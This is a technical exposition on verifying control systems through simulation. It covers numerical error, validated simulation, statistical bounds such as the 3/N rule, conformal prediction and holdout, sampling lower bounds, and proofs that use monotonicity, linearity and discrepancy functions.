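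Suppose an engineer makes the controller in setting B fifty times stronger, so that dx/dt = x³ − 50x. Every trajectory from the initial set now converges quickly to 0. But Euler's method with steps of 0.05 second takes the state from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.05 × (0.729 − 45), or about −1.31, because the initial rate is so fast that a whole step at that rate overshoots 0. The run enters the unsafe set after one step, although the true trajectory never does. With steps of 0.01 second, the run first goes to 0.46 and then settles.

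Errors can also hide a real failure, as they did in the three-second run from 1.001 with steps of 0.1. A simulator can also miss a failure that happens between steps. A car travelling at 30 metres per second crosses a five-metre danger zone in a sixth of a second. If the simulator calculates its position every half second, the positions are 15 metres apart, and most runs will contain no position inside the zone. Similarly, if a condition that should switch a hybrid system into another mode comes and goes between two steps, the simulator may never make the switch, and everything it calculates afterwards will be for the wrong mode.

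The competition's organisers check the reported violations with a separate program, which rejects some of them. One entrant, FalCAuN, treats time as a series of separate points. If something is required to happen at some time in a window, and it happens only between two of those points, FalCAuN reports a violation that didn't occur. Khandait and colleagues describe another case, in which an engine requirement applied only to throttle angles below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO found inputs just below that limit, but the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as invalid.

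The score helps to decide whether a simulated failure is real. In setting A, if the calculated x is never more than e away from the true x, the score is off by at most e. A score below −e proves a real failure, a score above e proves that this one start is safe over the horizon, and a score in between proves neither. The car's score of −0.21 proves a violation of AT1 in the model only if the error in its calculated speed stays below 0.21.

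Finding the error bound e is difficult. A textbook bound for Euler's method multiplies the step size by a factor that grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant times the horizon. For setting A, the constant is 11 between −2 and 2, so over three seconds the factor includes exp(33). With steps of 0.1, the bound on the error is about 60 trillion, which is correct but too large to be useful.

*Validated simulation* gets much tighter bounds by calculating them along the way. Instead of a single number, the program carries an interval that is guaranteed to contain the trajectory. One step of 0.1 second from 1.001 goes like this:

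1. Guess that x stays between 1.001 and 1.0015 during the step.
2. Find the range of the rate x³ − x on that interval. It lies between 0.002003 and 0.003007.
3. Multiply by the length of the step. After 0.1 second x must be between 1.0012003 and 1.0013007, and it can't have gone above 1.0013007 earlier in the step.
4. That is inside the guess, so the guess was justified. Otherwise, try a wider guess or a shorter step.

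The exact value, 1.0012218, is between the two bounds. Real programs also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can't push the true value outside the bounds.

The lower bound here is exactly the value from Euler's method, because the rate rises with x above 1 and Euler's method uses the rate at the start of each step. An Euler run therefore never gets ahead of the true trajectory here. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the run from 1.001 passes 2 at about 2.97 seconds. The true trajectory must pass 2 earlier, and the rounding errors are far too small to matter, so 1.001 is a proven counterexample for the three-second horizon.

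CORA, a program that computes over-approximations of reachable sets, includes such a check. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes it for systems with neural-network controllers. CORA first makes random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with guaranteed bounds, "as simulations are not sound". The concern is that a safe system might be declared unsafe, the reverse of the usual concern about soundness. The repeat confirms the violation if, at some moment, the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe set, because the true state is somewhere in the computed set. If the two sets only overlap, the result is still open. JuliaReach, another program in the competition, also starts from a single initial state and encloses its trajectory.

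The 2026 edition, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues), reports that CORA confirmed a violation in this way for a simple airplane model. The airplane's sideways position and three angles were supposed to stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds, and CORA found and confirmed the failure in under seven seconds of computing. CORA also confirmed a failure for one of two controllers that balance a double pendulum. For the other controller, it neither confirmed a violation nor proved safety, and returned "unknown".

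## What random runs establish: probability, not certainty

A thousand random ten-second runs of setting A have a 61% chance of showing no failure, although the system is unsafe. A batch without failures is still evidence that failures are rare. If 1% of the starts led to failure, a thousand random runs would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 batches, so after a batch without failures, the failing starts probably make up less than 1%. Statistics can make this reasoning exact, but it only estimates how often the system fails and cannot rule out failure.

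### The 3/N rule

Let p be the probability that a run from a randomly drawn start fails. If the engineer draws the starts independently, the probability that N runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. It shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5% when

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which means p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

After N clean runs, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that p, the probability of failure per run, is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N), because for any larger p fewer than one batch of N runs in twenty would be clean. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/N) is close to 1 − 3/N and the bound is close to 3/N. For a thousand clean runs, the exact formula gives 0.299%.

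According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), zero-failure testing is long established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where people mostly use it to work out how many runs a demonstration needs. Showing that the failure probability p is at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The same algebra works for other levels of confidence. If β is the accepted chance of a misleading clean batch, the bound is about ln(1/β)/N. Going from β = 1 in 20 to β = 1 in a billion raises the numerator from 3 to 20.7, so the same bound takes only about seven times as many runs. Making the bound a million times smaller takes a million times as many runs.

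In setting A with ten-second runs, p is about 0.05%. An engineer with a thousand clean runs correctly reports that p is at most 0.3%, but the system is still unsafe. Lowering that bound to the true value of p would take about 6,000 clean runs, and a batch of that size has a 95% chance of containing a failure. With the three-second horizon, it takes about 87,000 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting a failing start.

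The rule needs runs that are independent of each other and of the design. Runs in a guided search aren't independent, because each one depends on the results of earlier ones. If an optimiser makes 1,500 runs and finds no violation, that doesn't show p is below 3/1,500, since the optimiser may have made most of them in a small part of the initial set. Repeating the test until it passes also makes the rule invalid. Suppose p is 0.3%, so a batch of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of showing no violation. An engineer who makes an irrelevant change after each failed batch and reruns the test has a better than even chance of getting a batch with no violation within 14 attempts.

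### What the two probabilities mean

The statement "p is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.3% is an upper bound on the system's failure rate, meaning that at most three in a thousand random starts fail in the long run. The 95% describes the test, which a system with a higher failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is over many uses, not the chance that this particular system meets the bound. Suppose a thousand engineers each test a different system, and p is 0.5% in every one. About seven of them will see a thousand clean runs and wrongly report that p is at most 0.3%. The test still works as promised, because it misleads fewer than 5% of the engineers who use it. The chance that a given report is right also depends on how good such systems usually are, which the runs don't measure.

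Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, call p and the confidence the two "layers" of probability. Learning theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to the small p and "probably" to the confidence.

Both probabilities also depend on how the engineer draws the starts. A thousand clean runs with starts spread evenly over [−1, 1.001] support a bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, but only for starts drawn that way. If the system in service always starts between 0.999 and 1.001, about half of its starts lead to failure.

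Engineers can partly correct for a change in distribution if it is small and they know its size. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) measures the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the old samples to turn them into the new ones. Suppose this average is μ, and the engineer counts a tested sample as a failure if anything within a distance R of it fails. At most a fraction μ/R of the samples can move farther than R, because otherwise the average would exceed μ. The failure probability under the new distribution is therefore at most the failure probability in this stricter test plus μ/R.

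In setting A, the argument gives a valid but loose bound. Suppose every start in service is 0.001 higher than in the test. The share of failing starts doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, but even with unlimited testing and the best choice of R (about 0.045), the bound is 4.5%. For the move to starts between 0.999 and 1.001, the average distance is about 1, and the bound exceeds 100% for every R.

Pantazis and Chong also tried their method on a simulated system with two state variables. They tested the sets it produced on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different distribution, with initial states spread 5% more widely. The observed share of trajectories that left the sets was always below the bound.

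### Very small failure rates

For critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, supporting that with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing can't feasibly establish the very low failure rates such software requires. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But at such low rates, experiments can't establish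 that the failures are independent either.

RAND, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 3,000 would need five months, provided the software did not change during that time.

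Both calculations assume testing in real time, but simulation can be much faster. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. The resulting probability would describe the simulator and the mix of weather and faults its builders put into it, so an error in the model could hide a real failure rate far higher than one in a billion hours.

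Some reliability targets are less extreme. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that much embedded software (the programs inside machines) is small enough to test millions of times, and that knowing its reliability to within a factor of ten is enough for useful decisions about the whole system. It points out that engineers estimated the reliability of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as early as the 1990s. The method suits such software because it acts only on demand. A million tests without a failure, drawn in the proportions that the plant would produce, support a failure probability of at most three in a million per demand. If the plant calls on its shutdown system about once a year, that means an average of at most one missed shutdown in about 330,000 years. A flight controller acts many times a second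 throughout the flight, so it doesn't benefit from infrequent demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a different way to reach low rates, which relies on a prior belief that the software may have no serious faults at all. The probability that it survives n future demands is then the sum of two terms:

P(no faults) + P(some fault) × P(surviving n demands despite the fault).

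The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. If the evidence justifies 99% belief that the software has no serious faults, the probability that it never fails is at least 99%, however long it runs. Test runs then only have to show that early failure is unlikely if the software does have serious faults. Most of the confidence comes from the 99%, which has to be based on how people built and analysed the program.

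### Estimating the reachable set from runs

A bound on p requires a definition of failure before the runs begin. An engineer who doesn't have one yet may want to know which states the system can reach. Pantazis and Chong (2026) prove a result of this kind for errors in sensor readings in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*. With confidence 1 − β, the next recording has probability at most 1 − β^(1/N) of exceeding the largest error in N independent recordings. With β at 5%, this is the same as the bound for N clean runs. So after a thousand independent runs of any system, the next run has at most a 0.3% probability of exceeding the highest value recorded so far, with 95% confidence.

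*Scenario optimisation* extends this from a single limit to a whole region. The engineer chooses a family of shapes, such as intervals or ellipsoids, and calculates the smallest member that contains the end points of all N runs. Under some technical conditions, which include a convex optimisation problem, the probability ε that a new run ends outside satisfies a bound that depends on how many adjustable numbers d the shape has. With confidence 1 − β, ε is no larger than the value at which

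Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summing over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. A single upper limit has one adjustable number, and the formula reduces to (1 − ε)^N = β. An interval has two, and a thousand runs then give 0.47% at 95% confidence. An ellipsoid in six state variables has 27, and the same thousand runs give about 3.6%. The engineer may also discard some outlying runs to get a smaller shape, at the cost of a weaker bound.

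*Conformal prediction* adjusts the size of a set that someone has already estimated. The engineer scores, say, 99 new runs by how far out each one ended. The next run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the engineer resizes the set until it just includes the run with the 90th lowest score, the next run will end inside it with 90% probability.

That 90% is an average over all the batches of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. For one particular batch, the true figure may be 85% or 94%. Keeping it close to the target with high confidence takes many more runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) calculate in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that it takes 72,347 runs to get within half a percentage point of a 95% target, except for one chance in a billion. With a margin of five percentage points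 either way, 1,047 runs are enough.

The *holdout method* is the simplest. The engineer estimates a set by any means, fixes it, makes M fresh runs and counts how many end outside it. If none do, the upper bound on the probability of ending outside is 3/M at 95% confidence. If k do, the bound is the largest probability ε for which k or fewer out of M would still have a 5% chance. If one run in a thousand ends outside, the bound is 0.47%. The zero-failure test is the special case in which the fixed set is all the safe states.

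The 2026 comparison tested all three methods on the Duffing oscillator, a standard equation for a vibrating object whose motion can be chaotic. It used a fitted ellipsoid and allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of a misleading result. With 1,500 fresh runs, the holdout method proved that on average at most 2.26% of new runs would end outside the ellipsoid, and conformal prediction proved 2.80%. With 15,000 fresh runs, the bounds fell to 0.73% and 0.84%. Conformal prediction does worse here because its error rate has to be fixed in advance. To use the observed number of outliers, its proof must hold for every possible number at once, which lowers the confidence.

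They also prove that conformal prediction and a simple form of scenario optimisation produce identical sets when given matching settings. They recommend the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, scenario optimisation when the same runs have to supply both the set and its guarantee, and conformal prediction to repair a poor estimate.

In the 2025 paper's comparisons, setting some runs aside for checking gave tighter bounds in less time than using every run for both estimating and checking. With 3,000 runs of the Duffing oscillator, Dietrich and colleagues used half to estimate the set and half to check it, and proved a bound of 1.8% in about 15 seconds. A version of scenario optimisation that used all 3,000 runs for both purposes took 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5%. For a model of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, scenario optimisation took five and a half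 hours and gave a bound of 5.1%, while the best holdout split gave 1.9% in under a minute. The holdout method also handles whole trajectories. In one example, 138 of 1,500 fresh trajectories left the estimated region at some point, and the resulting bound was 14.4%.

A test can also sample only some of the unknowns. Ghosh and Duggirala (2021), in *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems*, study linear systems with uncertain coefficients. For each random choice of coefficients, they calculate the reachable set from all initial states, which is possible for linear systems, and then test statistically whether a candidate region contains it. The probability in their result therefore concerns only the choice of coefficients. If the region contains a system's reachable set, it contains that system's runs from every initial state.

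### Missing little probability can mean missing a lot of space

All these guarantees limit the probability that a run ends outside the estimated set, but not how far outside it can end. In Setting A, the lowest of a thousand random starts is on average about −0.998 and the highest about 0.999. After three seconds, the trajectories from these two starts are at −0.62 and 0.74, so the smallest interval containing all the end points is about [−0.62, 0.74]. Scenario optimisation correctly gives a limit of 0.47% on the share of new runs that will end outside this interval. But the true set of end points is [−1, 2.27]. The parts outside the interval come from 0.2% of the starts and make up 58% of the true set, including all the unsafe states.

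A violation can be both unlikely and large when the system stretches a tiny group of starting states over a wide range. This can also happen without stretching if the system has many state variables, as a short proof in Dietrich and colleagues' 2025 paper shows. Take a ball of starting states with radius 1 and a function h that is positive where the system violates its requirement. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L and random starts violate the requirement with probability ε. In d dimensions, a smaller ball with radius ε^(1/d) takes up exactly the fraction ε of the volume, so h can be positive throughout that ball and rise to L·ε^(1/d) at its centre.

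With one state variable and ε = 0.3%, the worst violation is 0.003L. With six variables it is 0.38L, because a ball with 38% of the radius holds only 0.3% of the volume. With d variables, pushing the worst violation below γ takes on the order of (L/γ)^d runs. An engineer who knows L and can do that many runs might as well space them evenly and get certainty, as the next section explains.

### How many runs it takes to find the whole shape

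Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculated how many random runs it takes to locate the reachable set in space. (This Liu is not the Liu of *Autonomous Flows*.) They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a state in either the estimated or the true reachable set to the nearest state in the other. If the error is below r, every reachable state is within r of the estimate, and every state in the estimate is within r of the reachable set. Their reachable set contains only the states at the end of the horizon.

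They assume four things:

- The system has no outside disturbances, and its rule has Lipschitz constant L.
- The initial set has the same volume as a ball of radius R in n dimensions.
- The initial set has no thin spikes: a ball of some fixed radius r₀ fits inside it against every point of its boundary.
- The runs are independent, and no part of the initial set has a sampling density below a fraction ρ of the uniform one.

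The number of runs that suffices follows from a covering argument. Two trajectories can drift apart by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a horizon T. A patch of radius r/2 around a reachable state therefore receives every trajectory that starts within e^(−LT)·r/2 of a suitable start. Allowing for starts near the boundary, a random run lands in the patch with probability at least

q = ρ · (e^(−LT) · r / 4R)^n.

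M = (8e^(LT)R/r)^n patches are enough to cover the whole reachable set. The probability that all N runs miss a given patch is at most e^(−Nq), so if N is at least ln(M/δ)/q, the runs hit every patch with probability at least 1 − δ. Every reachable state is then within r of the end point of some run.

The lower bound is the more important result for the argument about simulation. It says that if N is below

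½ · (e^(LT) · R / 2r)^n · ln(1/2δ),

then for any way of turning end points into an estimate, some system that meets the assumptions makes the estimate wrong by more than r with a probability above δ. Statisticians call such a bound *minimax*, because it concerns the best method on its worst case.

The proof uses two initial sets that are almost the same. Each is a ball with a small hole, slightly more than 2e^(−LT)·r in radius, and the holes are in different places. The system dx/dt = Lx expands everything by e^(LT), so by time T each hole has a radius of more than 2r, and no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. The runs can distinguish the two sets only if a run from one set starts in the other set's hole, which each run does with a probability of about (2e^(−LT)·r/R)^n.

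For a system with six state variables, L = 1, a horizon of T = 2, an accuracy of one tenth of R and δ = 5%, the lower bound is

½ × (7.389 × 10 / 2)^6 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 billion runs.

If r₀ is between about R/33 and R/4, a run has only about a four-in-ten-billion chance of telling the two systems apart. With uniform sampling, about 28 million billion runs provably suffice, which leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on the number of runs needed. In both bounds, each extra unit of time multiplies that number by e^6, about 400.

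That factor e^(nLT) is a worst case. A sequel, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026), replaces L with a number μ that is negative when neighbouring trajectories draw together. In one test, where trajectories spiralled inwards with μ = −1, the error of the estimate shrank to 13% of its initial value over two time units. The old factor e^(LT) would have allowed it to grow 3,800-fold. The sequel also covers initial sets with corners, which random starts rarely hit. In six dimensions, a cube fills only 1/64 of a small ball centred on one of its corners. With corners that sharp, the lower bound in the worked case rises from 2.9 billion to about 190 billion.

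The lower bounds apply only to a tester who sees nothing but the end points of independent runs. In the proofs, the two systems have the same dynamics and differ only in their initial sets, but an engineer usually knows the initial set. According to the sequel, the theorem doesn't cover methods that use knowledge of both the initial set and the dynamics. It also doesn't cover searches that choose each starting point based on earlier results.

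The July paper tested such a search on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. The state consists of each joint's angle and speed, so it has four, six or eight variables. The researchers compared uniform random starts with *adversarial sampling*, which repeatedly shifts the starts so that their end points move away from the middle of the cloud. In both cases the error fell roughly as a power of the number of runs. The table gives that power and the increase in runs needed to halve the error.

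| State variables | Power, uniform | Power, adversarial | Runs to halve the error, uniform | Runs to halve the error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | −0.354 | 12 times as many | 7 times |
| 6 | −0.209 | −0.270 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | −0.166 | −0.222 | 65 times | 23 times |

Choosing the starts by adversarial sampling made the error after 3,000 runs 39%, 36% and 31% smaller for the three arms, but the number of runs needed still grew with the number of variables. The sequel repeated the experiment with a slightly different initial set, a simpler adversarial method and a different measure of error. The error fell faster, and the gap between the two methods was smaller, with powers of −0.216 and −0.234 for eight variables. The error still fell more slowly as the number of variables grew. These are measurements on one family of machines, so they don't rule out a better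 search.

### The case for statistical evidence

Finding the shape of the reachable set takes billions of runs. Bounding the failure probability takes far fewer, and the 3/N rule doesn't depend on the number of state variables. A thousand runs without a failure give the same 0.3% bound for a thermostat as for a power grid. The rule also needs no equations, so it works on a black box or on the physical machine, where model error isn't a concern. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) defend probabilistic guarantees on these grounds. Turning those guarantees into certainty takes a Lipschitz constant and a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they argue that this is rarely worth it where sampling is acceptable.

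Many safety targets are rates, such as failures per flight hour or deaths per mile. Meeting such a target doesn't require proof that no starting state leads to failure, and a rare failure may be an acceptable risk in a machine that does a lot of good.

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how many people it applies to and on whether the tests resemble real use. Suppose the second insulin algorithm keeps a thousand randomly drawn model patients below 260 milligrams per decilitre. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of such patients would go above that level. If 100,000 people with the same mix of characteristics used the pump, up to 300 of them could do so. Lowering that upper limit to one person takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. With 1.5 million runs, the number in an experiment described later, it would fall to 0.2 if none failed.

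## When finitely many runs do amount to a proof

Two runs, one from each end of the initial set (−1 and 1.001), are enough to decide whether setting A is safe over any horizon. Trajectories on a line can't cross, so every other trajectory stays between these two. If the run from 1.001 stays below 2, as it does over two seconds, the system is safe over that horizon. If it passes 2, as it does over three seconds, that run is a counterexample.

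The argument that finitely many runs leave the question open doesn't apply here, because it assumes we know nothing more about the dynamics. We know that the state is a single number and that only one trajectory passes through each state. If we are sure of those two facts, we don't need the equation, so the method works even on a black box. The runs also have to be accurate, which validated simulation can guarantee.

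### Systems that keep their order

With two or more state variables, trajectories can go around each other, but some systems still keep them in order. One state is lower than another if none of its variables is larger. A system is *monotone* if trajectories that start in this order stay in it. According to *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), the order also holds under outside inputs, provided that the lower trajectory never receives the larger input.

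A house with two unheated rooms is an example, because a warmer kitchen can only warm the hall. Suppose one copy of the house starts out cooler than another in both rooms. For a room in the cooler house to become warmer than the same room in the other house, it would first have to reach the same temperature. At that moment the cooler house's other room is still no warmer than its counterpart, so the first room can't become the warmer of the two.

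For a monotone system, a run from the lowest start with the lowest inputs and a run from the highest start with the highest inputs enclose every other run. *Efficient Reachable Sets on Lie Groups Using Lie Algebra Monotonicity* (2024) describes this as the defining advantage of such systems. This also covers disturbances. If the outdoor temperature can switch between two values during the day, the always-cold and always-warm patterns bound all the others.

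Controllers often destroy this order because they are designed to counteract deviations. If two otherwise identical houses with thermostats are both being heated and one is slightly warmer, the warmer house reaches the upper limit first, its heater turns off, and it soon becomes the cooler one.

A weight on a spring shows how two runs can mislead an engineer who wrongly assumes that a system is monotone. In suitable units, its position p and velocity v follow dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −p. Both can start anywhere between −1 and 1. After 0.785 seconds, an eighth of a full swing, the run from (−1, −1) is at (−1.41, 0) and the run from (1, 1) is at (1.41, 0). If the system were monotone, these two runs would bound all the others, so every start would lead to a velocity of exactly 0. But the run from (−1, 1) has a velocity of 1.41.

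Two other corners give the right answer. Up to that moment, a higher starting position always lowers the later velocity and a higher starting velocity always raises it, so the highest velocity comes from (−1, 1) and the lowest from (1, −1). *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) proves that if each starting variable affects each later variable in the same direction for every start, two corner runs per variable give that variable's exact limits at the chosen time. For the spring, four runs give limits of −1.41 and 1.41 for both position and velocity.

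A single run of a different system can also give a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes *mixed monotone* systems, from which one can build a system with twice as many variables that tracks a lower and an upper limit for each original variable. For the spring, the upper limit on velocity changes at a rate equal to minus the lower limit on position, since a low position pushes the velocity up. One run of this four-variable system, started from the limits −1 and 1, ends with limits of −2.19 and 2.19 on both position and velocity. These limits are correct but wider than the exact ones. Building the larger system requires knowing something about the equations, such as bounds on how strongly each variable affects each rate of change.

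### Linear systems

In a linear system, each rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables, plus a term that doesn't depend on the state. The weights may vary with time. Write ξ(s, t) for the state at time t on the trajectory from s. Linear systems obey the superposition principle: for any centre c, directions v₁ to vₙ and weights a₁ to aₙ,

ξ(c + a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, t) = ξ(c, t) + a₁[ξ(c + v₁, t) − ξ(c, t)] + … + aₙ[ξ(c + vₙ, t) − ξ(c, t)].

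The right-hand side needs only n + 1 runs, one from the centre and one along each direction. Duggirala and Viswanathan, in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, use this to compute the reachable set at each moment. One of their examples is a car that moves along a line with a constant acceleration of 2. It has two state variables, so three runs are enough:

| Start (position, velocity) | State after 2 s |
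|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (13, 7) |
| (4, 3) | (14, 7) |
| (3, 4) | (15, 8) |

Each extra unit of starting position adds (1, 0) to the result, and each extra unit of starting velocity adds (2, 1). A car that starts from (3 + a, 3 + b) is therefore at (13 + a + 2b, 7 + b) after two seconds. If a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1, the position is between 10 and 16. If a wall stands at 15.5, the system is unsafe, because a car that starts from (4, 4) would be at 16 after two seconds. The same formula covers other sets of starts without new runs. If the starts fill a disc of radius 1 around (3, 3), the greatest position is 13 + √5, or about 15.24, so no car hits the wall within two seconds.

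A box of starting states in 50 variables has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion, but superposition needs only 51 runs. It doesn't require the system's equations, only the knowledge that the system is linear. Linearity rules out the hidden tube from the earlier construction, because changing a linear rule in only one small region makes it nonlinear.

With validated simulation, the method of Duggirala and Viswanathan gives one set guaranteed to contain all the reachable states and another that contains only reachable ones, so it can prove either safety or failure. In *Rigorous Simulation-Based Analysis of Linear Hybrid Systems*, Bak and Duggirala extend the method to systems that switch between linear modes. They track which weights a₁ to aₙ satisfy the conditions for staying in a mode or leaving it. Their program analyzed a model made of many copies of a helicopter, with over 1,000 variables,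 in about ten minutes. The program assumes exact arithmetic and checks states only at the simulator's time steps. The result therefore covers every run this simulator could make, but a trajectory might cross a narrow unsafe region between two steps.

The proof works only if the system is linear, and runs can't establish that. In the cubic system, runs from −1, 0 and 1 all stay where they began, as they would in a linear system in which nothing moves. An engineer who concluded that the system was linear would wrongly predict that a run from 1.001 also stays put, and would declare setting A safe.

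### Discrepancy functions

Most closed loops are neither monotone nor linear. A weaker kind of knowledge is still enough: a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, introduced the term *discrepancy function* for such a limit. In its simplest form it is a function β(x, x′, t) with two properties:

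- The trajectories from x and x′ are never more than β(x, x′, t) apart at time t.
- At any fixed time, β shrinks to 0 as x′ approaches x.

A Lipschitz constant L for the rule f always gives a bound β on the distance between two trajectories. If the trajectories are a distance d apart, their rates differ by at most L·d, so d grows at most exponentially at rate L. For trajectories starting at x and x′, the bound is β = |x − x′|·e^(Lt).

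With a discrepancy function, a run can speak for a whole ball of starts around its own. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, describe the resulting procedure:

1. Cover the initial set with balls.
2. Make a validated run from the centre of each ball.
3. Widen the run at each moment by the largest value of β for starts in the ball. The resulting tube contains every trajectory that starts there.
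4. If the tube misses the unsafe set, the whole ball is safe and needs no more attention.
5. If at some moment the widened set lies entirely inside the unsafe set, report that the system is unsafe.
6. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones and go back to step 2.
7. When no balls remain, report that the system is safe.

The procedure is sound, because the balls cover the initial set and each tube contains all the trajectories from its ball. It is also *relatively complete*, meaning that it stops with the right answer if the system is unsafe or *robustly safe*. A system is robustly safe if a positive distance separates the reachable set from the unsafe set. By the second property of β, the tubes become arbitrarily thin as the balls shrink, so if the system is robustly safe, they eventually avoid the unsafe set.

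Without a gap between the trajectories and the unsafe set, the loop may never end. Suppose the cubic system has the initial set [−1, 1] and the unsafe set contains every x with |x| > 1. No trajectory enters the unsafe set, but the trajectory from 1 stays on its edge, so any tube around that trajectory, however thin, overlaps the unsafe set. C2E2, the program built by Duggirala and colleagues, stops without a verdict when its balls reach a size of 10⁻⁷.

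Donzé and Maler avoid the endless loop by letting the user set a tolerance. If the tubes become thinner than the tolerance and some still touch the unsafe set, the method returns "uncertain". They tried this on a linear system with 50 variables, two of which had uncertain starting values. With the edge of the unsafe set at 2.6, a single run proved the system safe. With the edge at 2.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the method returned "uncertain" after 25 runs. When they reduced the tolerance to 0.01, they found a real violation after 63 runs.

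The number of runs needed for a proof depends mainly on the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Verification Using Simulation*, proved an upper limit on that number, based on this distance, for linear systems with uncertain inputs.

### Covering setting B

The number of runs needed is easy to calculate in Setting B. The gap is 0.1, and L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant between −1 and 1 because the slope 3x² − 1 never exceeds 2 in absolute value there.

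Over one second, the distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e², or 7.39. A tube that starts with radius r therefore ends with a radius of at most 7.39r, which stays below 0.1 if r is below 0.01353. Each run covers an interval of width 2r, so covering a width of 1.8 takes at least 1.8/(2 × 0.01353) = 66.5 runs, and 67 evenly spaced runs are enough. With 67 runs, the final radius is at most 0.0993, which leaves about 0.0007 for numerical error.

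The calculation is not circular, even though it uses the constant 2, which holds only between −1 and 1, to show that trajectories stay in that interval. To leave it, a trajectory would first have to drift 0.1 away from the run at the centre of its ball. Up to that moment both are inside the interval and the bound holds, so the drift is less than 0.1 and the trajectory never leaves.

Over five seconds the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the same calculation gives 198,239 runs. The same exponential growth appeared in the lower bounds for random runs.

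Adding variables increases the number of runs even more. Six independent copies of setting B have a six-dimensional cube of starting states, and covering it for one second takes 67⁶ runs, about 9 × 10¹⁰. At a millisecond per run, one computer would need almost three years. An engineer who knows that the copies don't affect each other needs to check only one, which takes 67 runs.

The refinement loop does better than even spacing because starts near 0 are much farther from the unsafe set than starts near 0.9. The loop begins with one ball of radius 0.9 around 0 and splits every ball that fails into two halves. The first three rounds, of 1, 2 and 4 runs, prove nothing. In the fourth round, of 8 runs, the four balls nearest 0 pass. The other four split into eight smaller balls, which all pass. The total is 23 runs, including those for balls that failed.

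Tightening the bound reduces the number of runs needed far more than arranging the runs better. The exact formula for the trajectories implies that no two trajectories in setting B ever get more than 2.26 times as far apart as they started. They separate a little near 0.9 and then converge. With that factor, 21 evenly spaced runs are enough for a proof over any horizon.

| Knowledge used for setting B | Runs for 1 s | Runs for 5 s |
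|---|---|---|
| Slope at most 2, evenly spaced starts | 67 | 198,239 |
| Slope at most 2, refinement loop | 23 | 65,535 |
| Separation at most 2.26-fold, evenly spaced starts | 21 | 21 |
| Trajectories on a line keep their order | 2 | 2 |

### Deriving a better bound

For most systems nobody has an exact formula, so Fan and Mitra calculate the tighter factor in short time steps along each run. For each step, they use the Lipschitz constant to find a rough region that certainly contains all the trajectories in the tube. Then they find the fastest rate at which trajectories can separate anywhere in that region. With one state variable, this rate is the largest slope of f. With several, it is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the partial derivatives of f, plus an allowance for how much that matrix varies across the region.

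This rate can be negative, unlike a Lipschitz constant. While a tube in setting B lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the slope is at most 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.25, so the tube narrows by at least 22% every second. The bound based on L = 2 would widen it more than sevenfold every second.

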